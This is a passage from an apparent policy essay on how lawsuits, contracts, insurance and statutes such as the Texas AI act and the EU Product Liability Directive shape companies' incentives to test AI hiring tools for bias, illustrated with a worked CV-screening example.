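This test depends on what the software does in practice. A vendor is doing the employer's job if its tool rejects people automatically, but not if the tool only puts CVs in alphabetical order. Most tools are somewhere in between, and the employer's settings may decide the matter. For example, a vendor might recommend that recruiters read every application, but an employer might set the tool to reject everyone who scores below 70. The vendor's tests may show that the scores were biased, but the employer's records are needed to show how many people lost a chance because of the cut-off.

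The vendor and the employer therefore each hold part of the evidence about the other. A sensible contract would require the vendor to share its test results and the employer to share its selection rates, and would settle who pays if the tool discriminates. The contract can't take away an applicant's right to sue, though, and a small vendor that promises to cover the employer's losses may not have enough money to do so.

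Once the plaintiffs have shown that a tool caused unequal results, some of the burden moves to the employer. Race and sex cases then depend on whether the tool is job-related, while in an age discrimination case the employer must prove it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. A study showing that the tool's scores predict job performance would help with either defence. But a company can hardly rely on such a study while using privilege to withhold the rest of its results.

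### Buyers and insurers

Buyers can reject a product without a legal finding. An employer can turn down the CV tool because it got only 81 of 100 cases right, or because the vendor wouldn't answer questions about the test. This makes purchasing the quickest of the four routes and the only one where weak evidence can be enough. It can also be unfair, since a buyer may reject a good product because of a flawed benchmark.

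Fisher Phillips advises employers to ask vendors how they test for bias and to require contractual assurances about discrimination and transparency. A contract can go further and turn a test result into a warranty. If the vendor promises at least 90% accuracy on the employer's own CVs, measured every three months by an agreed method, the employer only has to prove that accuracy fell below 90%, not that the vendor was deceptive or negligent. For this to work, the two sides must agree in advance on who judges the CVs and how many they will use. The number matters because a tool with a true accuracy of 90% would score below 90% by chance more than 40% of the time if tested on 100 CVs.

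Large buyers can get such terms, but a small clinic usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract. Buyers also mainly protect themselves, so an employer has much less reason to care about applicants who will never find out they were wrongly rejected than about those who might sue.

Insurers could put a price on risks that buyers ignore. An insurer covering 100 companies with similar tools, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $5 million claim, expects to pay $10 million a year, or $100,000 per company. If good testing halves the chance of a claim, the insurer could cut a tested company's premium by up to $50,000. But AI insurers have little claims history for judging whether testing halves the risk or barely changes it. A fault in one widely used model could also produce claims from all 100 companies at once, which is the kind of loss insurers most want to avoid.

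Some insurers exclude AI from their policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Others sell separate cover for AI and assess the system first. In 2025, for example, the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in its initial assessment. A company that wants this kind of insurance has to let someone assess its system, whether or not the law requires it.

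### Why a company may prefer not to test

Every route except purchasing can turn a company's own tests into evidence against it. Suppose the CV tool does discriminate, and losing a lawsuit would cost the vendor $10 million. Suppose also that the chance of losing is 20% if the vendor never tests, 5% if it tests and repairs the tool for $1 million, and 40% if it tests and does nothing:

- Never test: 0.20 × $10 million = $2 million
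- Test and repair: 0.05 × $10 million + $1 million = $1.5 million
- Test and do nothing: 0.40 × $10 million = $4 million

In this case the vendor saves money by testing. But if the repair costs more than $1.5 million, the cheapest choice is not to test. The figures are invented, but they suggest that the fear of creating evidence deters testing most where faults are expensive to fix, and those may be the faults outsiders most need to know about.

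The same fear affects outside evaluators. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names METR alongside the two developers as a subject of the FTC's inquiry. An evaluator's files may be very useful to the government, but a developer that voluntarily gives an evaluator access now has to consider who may obtain those files, and its lawyers may prefer a narrower test.

One answer is to make not testing a legal risk too. California's employment rules do this by letting a court consider a lack of testing. The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for products, including software, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the injured person has presented a plausible claim. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut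 this. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would help a patient harmed by medical software but not a rejected job applicant.

### Legal defences for companies that test

Another approach is to reward companies for looking for problems. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm or crime, and for a few other purposes. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A company has 60 days after notice to cure a violation, and penalties for violations that can't be cured run from $80,000 to $200,000.

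The act protects a company that discovers its own violation through feedback from users or others, through adversarial testing, or by following state agencies' guidelines. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A developer also isn't liable merely because someone else used its system in a prohibited way.

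The defence may matter less to the CV company than it seems. A ratio of 0.70 would not establish a violation of the Texas act, because unequal results alone don't prove intent. The defence also applies only to cases under this act, so it wouldn't stop applicants from suing under federal discrimination law, which is the greater danger for a vendor like Workday.

Other American laws have made a different bargain:

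| Protection | What the company has to do | Must it fix the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney–client privilege | Have lawyers direct the test in order to give legal advice | No |
| Texas's 2025 act | Discover the violation by testing, feedback or another listed method | Not expressly |
| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | Discover the violation and follow a recognised risk framework | Yes |
| Self-testing privilege for lenders | Run a voluntary test that produces new information | Yes, if a violation is likely |

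The lenders' privilege, which Congress added to fair lending law in 1996, seems the best designed of the four. A bank can send people with matching finances but different ethnic backgrounds to ask for a loan, and keep the results out of a lawsuit if it corrects any likely violation. It loses the protection if it uses the results in its defence. But the privilege is too narrow for most AI, because it doesn't cover an analysis of existing loan files, and testing a credit model on past applications would probably count as one.

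Critics of such defences object that they reward paperwork. NIST's framework calls for companies to assign responsibility and to identify, measure and manage risks, but it sets no pass mark. A company could follow it closely on paper and still choose easy tests. Texas law also does not expressly require a company to fix the problems it found before using the defence, although the attorney general's notice and the threat of further violations give the company a reason to fix them.

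Supporters fairly reply that a start-up can't know in advance what a judge will consider reasonable, but it can at least follow a written framework. Having to name the person responsible for a risk can also change how a company behaves, even without a pass mark. And if a defence required perfect results, the companies with the most problems to find would have no reason to start looking.

Legislators could keep most of this benefit with a narrower defence, limited to faults that a company found before anyone complained. The company would have to repair the fault, test again and give both sets of results to the regulator in confidence. The CV company would then need to show that its ratio had risen from 0.70, and the regulator could check the arithmetic. The defence should reduce penalties without blocking compensation claims from applicants rejected before the repair.
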